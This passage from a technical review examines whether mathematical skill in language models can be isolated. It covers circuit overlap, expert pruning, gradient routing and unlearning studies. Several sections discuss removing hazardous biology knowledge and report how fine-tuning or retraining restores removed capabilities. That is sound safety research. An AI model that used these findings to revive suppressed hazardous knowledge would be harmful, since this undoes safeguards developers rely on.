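The two calculation circuits, one found with digits and the other with number words, are almost interchangeable. The number-word circuit even works slightly better on digits than the digit circuit does. Naganna and colleagues similarly found a core of neurons for symbols, words and code. The circuits therefore probably don't depend mainly on notation. Neither calculation circuit helps with grammar in Qwen3-8B. The separation is less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where the calculation circuits scored 0.25 and 0.30 on subject-verb agreement, compared with 1.60 for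 the circuit found with agreement itself.

Spelling out is harder to separate from calculating. A model can spell out an expression without working out its value, but the spelling circuit still reached 0.48 on calculation, four fifths of the calculation circuit's score. Kisako and colleagues suspect that spelling out takes fewer than 2.5% of the edges, so the circuit includes spare edges that happen to help with calculation. The spelling circuit transferred less when they used the smallest version that reached 0.85 on spelling out. The two tasks may also share some computation, because both require the model to read the numbers and move them to the last position.

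The calculation circuit is also incomplete, since it reproduces only 60% of the model's preference on its own task. A model reduced to these edges would lose a good part of its arithmetic as well as its grammar.

### Parsing and word problems

Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure, and linguists have long debated whether people process them the same way. If a model used one parser for both, the circuit for parsing each one should also work on the other. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored only 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions.

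The circuit for parsing expressions didn't help much with calculation either, reaching 0.24. This is odd if the model first decides which operation to do and then does it, as people learn to at school. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may handle several terms at once, using heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues found, rather than parsing expressions this way. That could also explain why arithmetic shares so little with grammar, since a sentence parser wouldn't help a model that doesn't treat expressions as nested structures.

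In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculating in digits had a high faithfulness score of 0.80 on word problems, but this is weak evidence that the model solves both in a similar way. The models had to give the answer at once, and their accuracy ranged from 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.8%. Llama 3.1 8B can solve most GSM8K problems when it writes out its steps. Faithfulness also compares only the answers to two versions of a problem, so a circuit can score well even if the model would have given some third, wrong answer. Kisako and colleagues present word problems only as a point of reference.

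### Why low overlap does not prove independence

Kisako and colleagues also found that the circuits generally share few edges. They warn that this doesn't make the circuits independent, because they may depend heavily on the few edges they share. For example, two circuits with 1,000 edges each that share 100 would overlap by only about 5% (100 of 1,900 distinct edges). But if the shared edges carry the numbers in a problem to the last position, removing them would disable both circuits.

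Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, show that low overlap between circuits can be weak evidence that mathematics is separate from language. They compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models, then added simple arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. The arithmetic circuit overlapped little with any of the others, even the one for completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, a task that also requires the model to work with numbers.

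Arithmetic's low overlap with other tasks is not unusual, because most of the other tasks also had little in common with each other. The median overlap was 15% between two tasks about grammar or word meaning, and 11% between one of these tasks and one that needs reasoning or knowledge. This method seems to find low overlap between almost any two tasks, so the result for arithmetic is weak evidence that arithmetic has a separate place in the model.

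However, every circuit included every MLP block in the model, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". It may explain why the circuit for subject-verb agreement reached 0.24 on calculation in Qwen3-8B, even though the calculation circuit did nothing for agreement. The agreement circuit may include some general components that are also used in calculation. Even if arithmetic uses its own connections, extracting it may therefore require keeping the blocks that those connections join.

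### Choosing units by their activity

Other researchers have looked for mathematical units using contrast localizers, a simpler method from brain imaging, and mostly failed to find them. Neuroscientists use this method to find the brain regions involved in a task by looking for places where activity differs between that task and a similar control task.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this to mathematics by giving ten models 100 hard sums, with numbers from 100 to 200, and 100 easy ones, with numbers from 1 to 20. Their units were the individual entries of the residual stream after each layer. For each unit they calculated

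t = (average activity on hard sums − average activity on easy sums) ÷ standard error of the difference

They set the 1% of units with the highest t to zero and tested the models on a multiple-choice version of MATH, where guessing would score 25%. They found signs of specialized units in three models, which are the first three in this table:

| Model | Intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
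|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |

Only Phi-3.5 Mini gives convincing evidence. Llama 2 13B was hardly better than guessing to begin with, and the effect in Gemma is small. In Qwen2.5 3B, random units did just as much damage as the selected ones.

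A larger test was even less favourable. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same hard and easy sums on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, five of which also take images. They compared the top 1% of units with random units and with the 1% with the lowest t. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing either other group, and on MATH, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage.

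To find units for reasoning about other minds, they also compared the model's responses to stories about people's false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Removing these units impaired performance on three tests of that ability less than removing the units chosen using sums.

Jamaa and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked units as the least active, so they expected disabling them to be harmless. But by the formula, a unit with a very low t is consistently more active on easy sums than on hard ones, and may well take part in arithmetic. The random units are the better control, and disabling the selected units did no more damage than disabling those either.

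### Why activity and causal effect disagree

These failures don't contradict the findings of Han and colleagues, because a contrast localizer can easily pick units that have no effect on the answer. It measures only how much a unit's activity changes, which is roughly the first half of the attribution score. In the invented example, neurons A and B change by the same amount between the two problems, so a method based on activity would score them equally. Attribution patching gives neuron B a score of zero because its gradient is zero.

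Comparing hard sums with easy ones is also a poor way to locate arithmetic in a model. The model has to add or subtract in both, so the comparison removes much of what they have in common. The remaining units may include some that respond to large numbers, which need not matter for a competition problem in algebra or geometry. Attribution patching similarly misses neurons like C, but the neurons it does find affect the answer.

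The type of unit removed also differs. Setting an entry of the residual stream to zero can disrupt many more abilities than removing a single MLP neuron, because every earlier head and MLP block can write to that entry. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few of these entries have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that models break down if these values are even slightly imprecise. They argue that methods based on differences in activity tend to select these large entries, and that removing them damages a model whatever their role.

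The results for language depend heavily on the method. AlKhamissi and colleagues also contrasted sentences with lists of invented words, and this localizer did find important units in all ten models they tested. After they removed the top 1% of these units, Mistral 7B could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and repeated "fool" instead. They note that a model in this state can't do any task posed in words. When Han and colleagues changed the language neurons they had identified, however, scores in other domains fell by less than half a point. Those neurons distinguish pairs such as "stand" and "stands", while the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues removed seem to include what a model needs to read and write at all. A math-only model might not need many of the neurons for grammatical detail, but it would still need to understand the question.

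## Keeping only the experts that mathematics uses

Nearly all the experiments so far removed a part of a model and measured what the model lost. With a mixture-of-experts model, an engineer can come closer to extracting mathematical skill by finding the experts that the model uses for mathematics, deleting the rest and testing what remains. These models already leave most of their experts idle on any one token, so they tolerate such cuts better than the model that performed poorly when left with little more than its mathematics heads. Researchers have studied deleting experts so much because it also saves a lot of memory. Most of them want a model that is cheaper to run, though, which needn't have a narrower range of skills.

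### How to score an expert

When the residual stream h for a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the router computes a number for each expert and picks the few experts with the highest numbers. It also gives each of these a gate value, which sets how strongly the expert's output counts:

new h = h + Σ over the chosen experts of (gate × expert's output)

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, each layer has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert also runs on every token.

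The simplest way to find the experts for mathematics is to run the model on sample problems and count how often the router picks each one. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, use a more detailed score in a method they call EASY-EP:

score = Σ over tokens of gate × size of the expert's output × (1 − similarity)

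The first two factors measure how much an expert adds to the stream. An expert with a gate of 0.6 and an output of size 1 adds 0.6, while one with a gate of 0.3 and an output of size 4 adds 1.2. The similarity compares the direction of the stream before and after the experts add to it. If the similarity is 0.99, the experts hardly changed the stream's direction for this token, so the token gets a weight of 0.01. If it is 0.8, the weight is 0.2.

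Dong and colleagues sampled 25 problems, had the full model solve them, and computed the scores in a single run over the problems and solutions. They then kept the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deleted the others, without retraining the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 with half its experts

They tested the method on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek-V3-0324, which isn't a reasoning model. Both have 256 experts per layer. The sample problems came from the 2023 AIME, an American high-school competition that is much harder than GSM8K. The pruned models then took the AIME of the next two years and a 2025 tournament called HMMT:

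| Model | Test | All 256 experts | 128 kept | 64 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | AIME 2024 | 77.1% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| R1 | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.3% | 55.1% |
| R1 | HMMT 2025 | 44.4% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| V3 | AIME 2024 | 55.7% | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| V3 | AIME 2025 | 47.7% | 46.9% | 41.6% |
| V3 | HMMT 2025 | 28.8% | 31.6% | 28.9% |

Half the experts are enough for these problems, and a quarter are nearly enough for some of them. The small gains mean little, since the AIME has only 30 problems a year.

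Performance depends heavily on which experts remain. With 128 random experts, R1 solved only 8.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. This is better evidence of localization than Michaud and colleagues got from pruning Llama for Python, where random cuts worked as well as targeted ones. But Michaud and colleagues retrained their models after pruning and Dong and colleagues did not, so a randomly pruned R1 might also recover much of its mathematical skill with training. Performance also depends on how the experts are scored. Ranking them by their gate values alone gave 70.1% with 128 experts but only 2.7% with 64.

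The set of experts is fairly stable across competitions. Dong and colleagues ranked the experts by gate value on AIME 2023, 2024 and 2025 and on HMMT, and any two of the top-128 lists shared more than 84% of their experts. Two random lists would share half. But overlap can be a poor guide to performance. The lists based on gate values and on simple counts overlapped by about 90%, yet R1 scored 70.1% on AIME 2024 with the gate-value list and 19.3% with the count list. The experts picked with AIME 2023 also worked on the other three competitions, which is more convincing evidence of stability than the overlap. All four competitions ask for short answers, so the same experts might not be enough for writing proofs.

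### What the mathematics version can still do

Dong and colleagues also tested the pruned versions of R1 on other subjects. Each of the last three rows is a version with 128 experts per layer:

| Samples used to pick experts | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Medicine | Finance | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 82.1% | 40.5% |
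| Mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 58.2% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% | 16.0% |
| Science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 4.2% |

The mathematics version is narrower than the full model. It lost half its score in medicine and nearly all its ability to operate a computer. But it kept nearly three quarters of its programming score, so it isn't a math-only model. On the science test, where guessing gives 25%, it also kept about half of the full model's advantage over guessing. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning for one field preserves a core of experts for general reasoning.

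The low scores don't prove that the model has permanently lost the missing abilities, either. It may only have become worse at finishing long answers, and a little retraining might repair that. This matters for anyone who wants a narrow model for safety reasons, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

R1 can also do without many of its experts. When Dong and colleagues averaged the scores over all six fields and kept a single set of 128 experts, the model still scored 75.9% on AIME 2024, 57.6% in programming and 70.4% in science. If half the experts can serve all these fields, a high mathematics score with half the experts shows that the model can be compressed, but it doesn't show that mathematical skill is separate from other skills. The version with 64 experts may be much more specialized, but Dong and colleagues report only its mathematics results.

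They also ran the opposite experiment, which separates the fields more directly. Removing the experts that ranked in the top 128 for mathematics but not for science or programming lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.1% to 67.3%, while science fell by less than two points and programming rose by two. Removing the experts that ranked highly only for science lowered the science score to 59.1% but did not lower the mathematics score. This is a double dissociation, but the effects are small. R1 still solved two thirds of the AIME problems without its mathematics-only experts, so it must do most of its mathematics with experts that other fields also use. A version that keeps enough experts for mathematics will therefore keep much of what science and programming need.

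### Neurons within and across experts

Experts may be too coarse a unit, since each contains hundreds of neurons or more. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in the routed experts of six models with a measure they call RAMP:

score = √(Σ over tokens of (gate × activation)²) × size of the neuron's outgoing vector

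The score is the overall size of what the neuron writes to the stream on a given kind of text. Zhou and colleagues computed it for nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

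The neurons are also spread unevenly among the experts. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that appeared on only one group's list. But these neurons made up only 28% to 40% of each list. An expert can therefore be partly specialized in mathematics and still contain many neurons for other things, so keeping or deleting whole experts is bound to be imprecise.

The format of a question also affects which neurons a search finds. For the same kind of content, the lists from multiple-choice questions and from written answers shared only 35% of their neurons on average. A search that uses multiple-choice mathematics questions could therefore miss neurons that the model needs to write a solution.

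Zhou and colleagues then used the scores for pruning, but with the opposite aim to a math-only model. They added up each neuron's scores over eleven fields and kept one shared set of neurons for all of them. The table gives the average share of the original score that each model kept over 13 tasks:

| Model | 50% of neurons | 75% of neurons | 90% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61% | 93% | 97% |
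| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66% | 91% | 101% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| OLMoE | 83% | 95% | 96% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons does little harm to anything the models do. An engineer who prunes a model for mathematics and stops at a quarter will probably have removed mostly spare capacity.

He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, scored each neuron in Qwen1.5-MoE by its average squared gradient on 128 GSM8K math problems, which estimates how much the model's predictions depend on that neuron. They then removed the lower-scoring half of the neurons in every expert, and GSM8K accuracy fell only from 35.9% to 35.0%. Removing half of the experts instead, using the same kind of score, lowered it to 18.0%.

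However, the neuron-pruned model did not keep its mathematical ability as a whole. Its score on the harder MATH problems fell from 13.0% to 4.7%, a loss of nearly two thirds, while its average on three tests of general knowledge fell only from 59.8% to 49.4%. Its programming score fell from 28.6% to 5.6%. The method kept what the model needs for GSM8K and incidentally preserved much of its general knowledge.

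### The samples decide what survives

The kind of text in the sample matters as much as its subject. Dong and colleagues picked 128 experts for R1 with several kinds of sample and tested each version on AIME 2024:

| Sample | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Problems with R1's own solutions | 79.2% |
| Problems only | 66.0% |
| Mathematical text of the kind used in pretraining | 29.3% |
| General web text | 0.0% |

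Ordinary mathematical text was not enough to identify the experts needed for the AIME, which suggests that the router does not send all mathematics to the same experts. Some of the experts needed for the AIME seem to be for writing long solutions in R1's own style. To build a theorem prover, an engineer would presumably have to select experts using samples of Lean proofs.

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in other models. Changing the field of the sample text altered the set of deleted experts four to nine times as much as drawing a new sample of general text did. Removing half of OLMoE's experts, chosen using mathematical text, lowered its GSM8K score only from 45.5% to 44.3%. Replacing just a quarter of the experts with their average outputs did more damage when the choice was based on general text. The models then kept only 5%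 to 65% of their GSM8K scores, though they kept at least 92% of their scores on general multiple-choice tests.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, attribute such losses to how experts are selected. On general text, experts that contribute a little everywhere look more useful than specialists that are seldom used. When Hu and colleagues used web text to choose two of the eight experts to remove from each layer of Mixtral, the model scored 28.7% on GSM8K. It scored 51.3% with a method that used mixed samples and kept experts with different strengths.

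When the experts to keep are chosen using mathematical samples, a model can be pruned without lowering its score on a mathematics test. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports 89.8% on GSM8K for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts, compared with 89.1% for the full model. The choice of samples mattered less in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) got 40.8% on a mathematics test and 58.5% on MMLU with samples from MATH. With web text, they got 38.9% and 61.7%. Both pruned versions scored higher than the intact model, which got 36.5% and 56.3%, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

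How well two fields can share a pruned model depends on the fields. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares code with Wikipedia text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On code, the top 128 experts for code receive 81.3% of the routing weight, while the top 128 for Wikipedia receive 38.0%. Together the two lists cover 198 of the model's 256 experts, so they share 58, slightly fewer than the 64 expected by chance. The paper concludes that no general-purpose model with half the experts is possible. R1's single set of 128 experts for six fields suggests otherwise, at least for accuracy, although mathematics, science and programming may be closer to each other than code is to an encyclopedia.

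Pruning with samples from many fields can also preserve some abilities while damaging another. When Zhou and colleagues used samples from eleven fields to choose which half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's neurons to keep, the pruned model solved 4.0% of the problems in a programming test. It solved 66.8% when they used samples from only the five fields that require written answers.

### What every pruned model keeps

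Expert pruning leaves most kinds of component intact. He et al. do not compress the attention layers, the router, the normalization or the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). Zhou et al. also keep the shared experts. Because the routed experts hold most of the weights, halving them still shrinks the whole model by 43% to 48%.

Expert pruning therefore leaves all the attention heads in place, including those that fetch numbers, those that many tasks need and those that serve only other subjects. This is probably a large part of why it works where keeping only the mathematics heads did not. It also means these experiments can't show which heads a math-only model could do without.

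The model can still read the problem, partly because of its attention layers and partly because of the experts that are kept. The samples are word problems and solutions in ordinary language, so any expert needed for such language gets a high score. In R1, the top experts for mathematics, science and programming overlap most in the early layers, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that those experts do more general work.

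He and colleagues found a core of neurons that both mathematics and general knowledge depend on. They made a separate half-size version of Qwen1.5-MoE's experts for each of eight tasks, and 4.88% of the expert weights appeared in all eight versions. Removing this core reduced the model's score to zero on GSM8K and to 1.7% on general knowledge. Guessing would score about 25% on the knowledge tests, so the model could evidently no longer give an answer in the required form.

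A few neurons can look specific to mathematics even though other tasks also use them. He et al. zeroed the 12 neurons, out of 1.35 million, with the highest scores on GSM8K. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, while the general knowledge score fell by only three points. But the programming score fell from 28.6% to 10.7%, and attention to the marker that opens every text dropped by about 70% in the middle layers. They conclude that the deletion disrupted the model's ability to generate text over many steps, which multiple-choice questions hardly require.

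After experts are deleted, the router sends each token to the best remaining ones, and an engineer has to decide whether to raise their gate values to make up for the missing experts. Ali and colleagues found that raising them lowered scores by 0.8 to 8.5 points in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers were trained without this adjustment. But to keep the gate values at their original scale, the pruned model has to store the router's weights for the deleted experts.

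### From dense models to experts

The first attempts to separate a skill in this way used dense models, which run the whole MLP on every token. In 2023, researchers working with Meta's OPT and Galactica models deleted the neurons that fired much more often on code than on general text, or the reverse, and measured how well the models predicted the next token of each. On a scale from 0%, where both abilities decline together, to 100%, where one disappears before the other suffers, the larger models reached about 65% to 75%. Separating Python from other code was much harder, and the scores reached at most about 35%. The attention heads seemed more general than the MLP neurons. The tests did not check whether the models could still write working programs, and the general text included some code.

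Michaud and colleagues later asked why anyone should cut down a general model instead of training a narrow one from the start. They trained networks on a toy task that required combining four simple skills. 27 of 40 networks learned the combination when the training data also included the simple skills on their own, but none did when the data contained only the combination, even though the number of combination examples was the same. If mathematics has a similar structure, building a strong narrow model may require training a broad one first and then cutting it down.

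In similar small networks, pruning for one task often left part of another that the researchers wanted to remove. They got a cleaner separation by first training the network further on the wanted task with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together:

loss = error on the wanted task + λ · Σ over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

If a neuron contributes too little to the wanted task to offset its penalty, its weights shrink until it can be deleted. The model did not regain its ability on the unwanted task after this treatment. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the penalty was less efficient than simply pruning and then retraining.

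The coding version of the experiment has since worked much better in mixture-of-experts models. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed half the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, choosing which to remove with samples that were 70% code and 30% general text. The pruned model solved 89.6% of problems in one programming test, up from 89.0%, and 72.8% in another, down from 77.2%. Its perplexity on general chat rose sharply, from 5.2 to 12.0, but perplexity doesn't show which abilities were lost. Jha also found a pruned model that had better perplexity than the original but a solve rate 58 percentage points lower.

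Jha also tried to keep only the experts specific to code, ranking each by its contribution to code divided by its contribution to general text. The 2023 experiments had ranked neurons by a similar ratio. The ratio separated the coding experts from the rest, but a model made of those experts wrote worse programs, and the more weight Jha gave to the ratio, the worse the programs got. An expert that matters equally for everything has a ratio of about one, so it ranks below an expert that contributes a little to code and even less to general text, even if the model can't write code without the first. This kind of ratio is useful for deleting a skill, because it finds parts that can be removed with little harm to other abilities, but keeping a skill requires the experts that contribute most to it, whatever else they do.

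## Training a model to keep a skill in its own part

An engineer who prunes a finished mixture-of-experts model has to work with the division of labour its router learned. In DeepSeek-R1, many experts for mathematics also served programming and science. The alternative is to decide during training where a skill will go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Their method lets chosen text change only chosen parts of the network, so that deleting those parts later should delete what the model learned from the text.

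### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, the backward pass calculates a gradient for every weight. Any text can therefore change any weight, and nothing stops the model from using the same neuron for algebra and for recipes.

Gradient routing adds a mask, a number for each neuron that depends on the text. Cloud and colleagues replace a neuron's activation *a* with

mask × a + (1 − mask) × fixed(a)

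where fixed(a) has the same value as *a*, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. It affects only learning. With a mask of 1, the neuron learns as usual. With a mask of 0, no gradient passes back through it, and the text can't change the weights that feed it. To keep a subject in 80 neurons of a layer, an engineer gives those neurons a mask of 1 and all the others a mask of 0 whenever the model reads about that subject.

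Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove the topic of forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They counted any story with a word such as "tree" or "woodland" as a forest story, which covered a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers, used gradient routing to direct words from the forest stories to them, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. For comparison, they trained a new model without the forest stories. When they labelled every forest story, leaving the stories out removed the topic in a way that was harder to undo. But when some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the topic, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. It also made the model worse at the other stories.

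Gradient routing can work even when some data is unlabelled, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful about forests, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories. This leaves fewer errors for training to correct, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, and that entry came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento too. Absorption would be useful for mathematics, which appears unlabelled in news reports and physics papers. But it would also make the boundary of the skill hard to control, since the mathematical part might absorb some physics as well.

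In the largest model in that study, which had 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss more on ordinary educational text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). The increase was larger on biology only after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps. When they then retrained it on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

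### A stricter mask

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, revised the method and call their version selective gradient masking. A mask on a neuron's activation leaves its outgoing weights free to learn, and it also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers. They therefore calculate all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. They also switch off the removable part whenever the model reads text that certainly belongs elsewhere:

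| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | The removable part |
| Labelled as something else | All but the removable part | The rest of the model |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rest of the model thus gets practice at working alone, which should reduce the damage when the engineer deletes the removable part.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish and measured how much had leaked into the rest of the model. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. The leakage fell steadily as the model's size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

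They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed the part meant to hold biology. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, and the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. At equal performance on general subjects, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without them, probably because other articles also contain some biology. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

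To check whether the biology was really gone, they retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had learned it normally:

| How they removed biology | Steps to recover it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

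RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a standard way to remove knowledge from a finished model, trains the model to produce meaningless activations on the unwanted text. The table suggests that RMU mostly hides the knowledge, while masking keeps most of it out of the rest of the network. Part of masking's advantage may come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same general performance, the two models recovered at a similar pace towards the end. All these results measure how well a small model predicts text, not whether it can answer questions or carry out a task.

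### Moving a skill into new experts

Selective gradient masking requires training from scratch, as does GRAM, a modular method from 2026 for controlling access to a model's capabilities. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start from finished mixture-of-experts models and move hazardous knowledge into new experts that they can delete. Their method, REX, works as follows:

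1. Count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text, and subtract how often it picks the expert on general text. In each layer, copy the experts with the largest differences, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts and can't use the copies. The router learns from both.
3. Add penalties that make the router send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
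4. Delete the copies, then apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

The original experts gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because nothing trains them to keep it. The last step is needed because the attention layers and shared experts stay frozen throughout and may also hold some of that knowledge.

REX works on far larger models than the earlier methods. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 points, while the MMLU score changed by less than three points. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the REX model and models treated with nine other methods on 250 million tokens of ordinary training data. Fine-tuning raised the REX model's WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 42.8%. It raised the score for RMU, the best of the other methods in this test, from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

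However, REX puts the hazardous experts back for this fine-tuning and removes them again afterwards, so they can absorb much of the knowledge that training might otherwise revive in the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it doesn't have those experts. The result therefore supports REX as a method for developers, but it doesn't rule out that outsiders could restore the knowledge.

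### Modules for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge

Gradient routing sets aside one part of a model for one subject, whereas AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided a whole model into four modules. The modules are named after networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, the last of which also covers memory. They started from five small models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, made four copies of every layer, and added a router that sends each token to one copy per layer. Unlike ordinary experts, each copy has its own attention heads as well as an MLP.

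The researchers had GPT-4o assign every sentence in 3,055 worked examples to one of the four modules. They then trained the model in three stages. In the first, they trained each module only on its own sentences. In the second, they froze the modules and trained the router on the same examples. In the third, they trained everything together on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and no rule to keep the modules separate. The modules largely kept their separate roles, although this last stage was by far the longest.

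Removing the logic module caused a large drop in scores on both GSM8K and MATH. Removing the social module slightly improved both scores, so the drop was probably not just the effect of losing any module. But removing the language module lowered scores on every benchmark, and in the first experiments it usually reduced them to about chance. MATH scores fell less, probably because the problems contain so many formulas. The modules were also less clearly separated outside mathematics. For example, removing the world module lowered scores on social questions in BigBench-Hard.

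The logic module is the closest thing in these studies to a built-in part for mathematics, but it is broader. Of the 1,027 examples chosen for it, 627 were mathematical problems, 200 were about logic and 200 were about physics. A contrast localizer based on hard and easy sums had mostly failed to find mathematical units in ordinary models, but here it picked out mainly this module.

Keeping the logic module and deleting the other three might not produce a narrow model. Each module began as a copy of every layer in a general model, so the logic module alone is a complete model of the original size that started with all of the original's knowledge. When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept only this module, it still answered a user's illogical question with step-by-step reasoning and some Python code. The training determines which module the model uses for a given token, but it may do much less to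 limit what each module can do by itself.

### Whether a removed skill is gone

Shilov and colleagues' retraining test showed that a skill can disappear from a model's answers and still be easy to restore. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this with arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and problems in all four operations, some written as equations and others as short stories. They then tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

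This is a demanding test of separation, since Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons for different operations in Llama 3 8B overlap by more than half. Yet it took only ten training steps to suppress the unwanted operations. On multiplication and division problems, Lee and colleagues trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, and on addition and subtraction problems they trained it as usual. They also tried RMU:

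| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After even spreading | 80% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

Next, they retrained the edited models on English text mixed with multiplication and division for up to 500 steps, or about 2 million tokens, compared with about 100 million in the original training. They tried ten learning rates and counted the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The models quickly regained the lost operations. The ten steps had evidently changed the model's answers without removing most of what it needed to multiply.

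In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that an existing model (the teacher) gives to each next token. Lee and colleagues started the student from random weights, used the edited model as its teacher, and trained it for as many steps as the original model. The student learned to add and subtract, but was much slower than its teacher to relearn multiplication and division, in some cases almost as slow as a model that had never seen these operations. Distillation helped less when the teacher had been edited with RMU, which had removed less of the multiplication skill and done more damage to addition.

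A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the starting weights matter. They trained a model on only addition, subtraction and English, then used it as the teacher for two students. One student started as the original model, which could multiply, and the other started with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, so ordinary tests of their answers would not have told them apart. But when retrained on multiplication, the first student relearned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

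Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random noise

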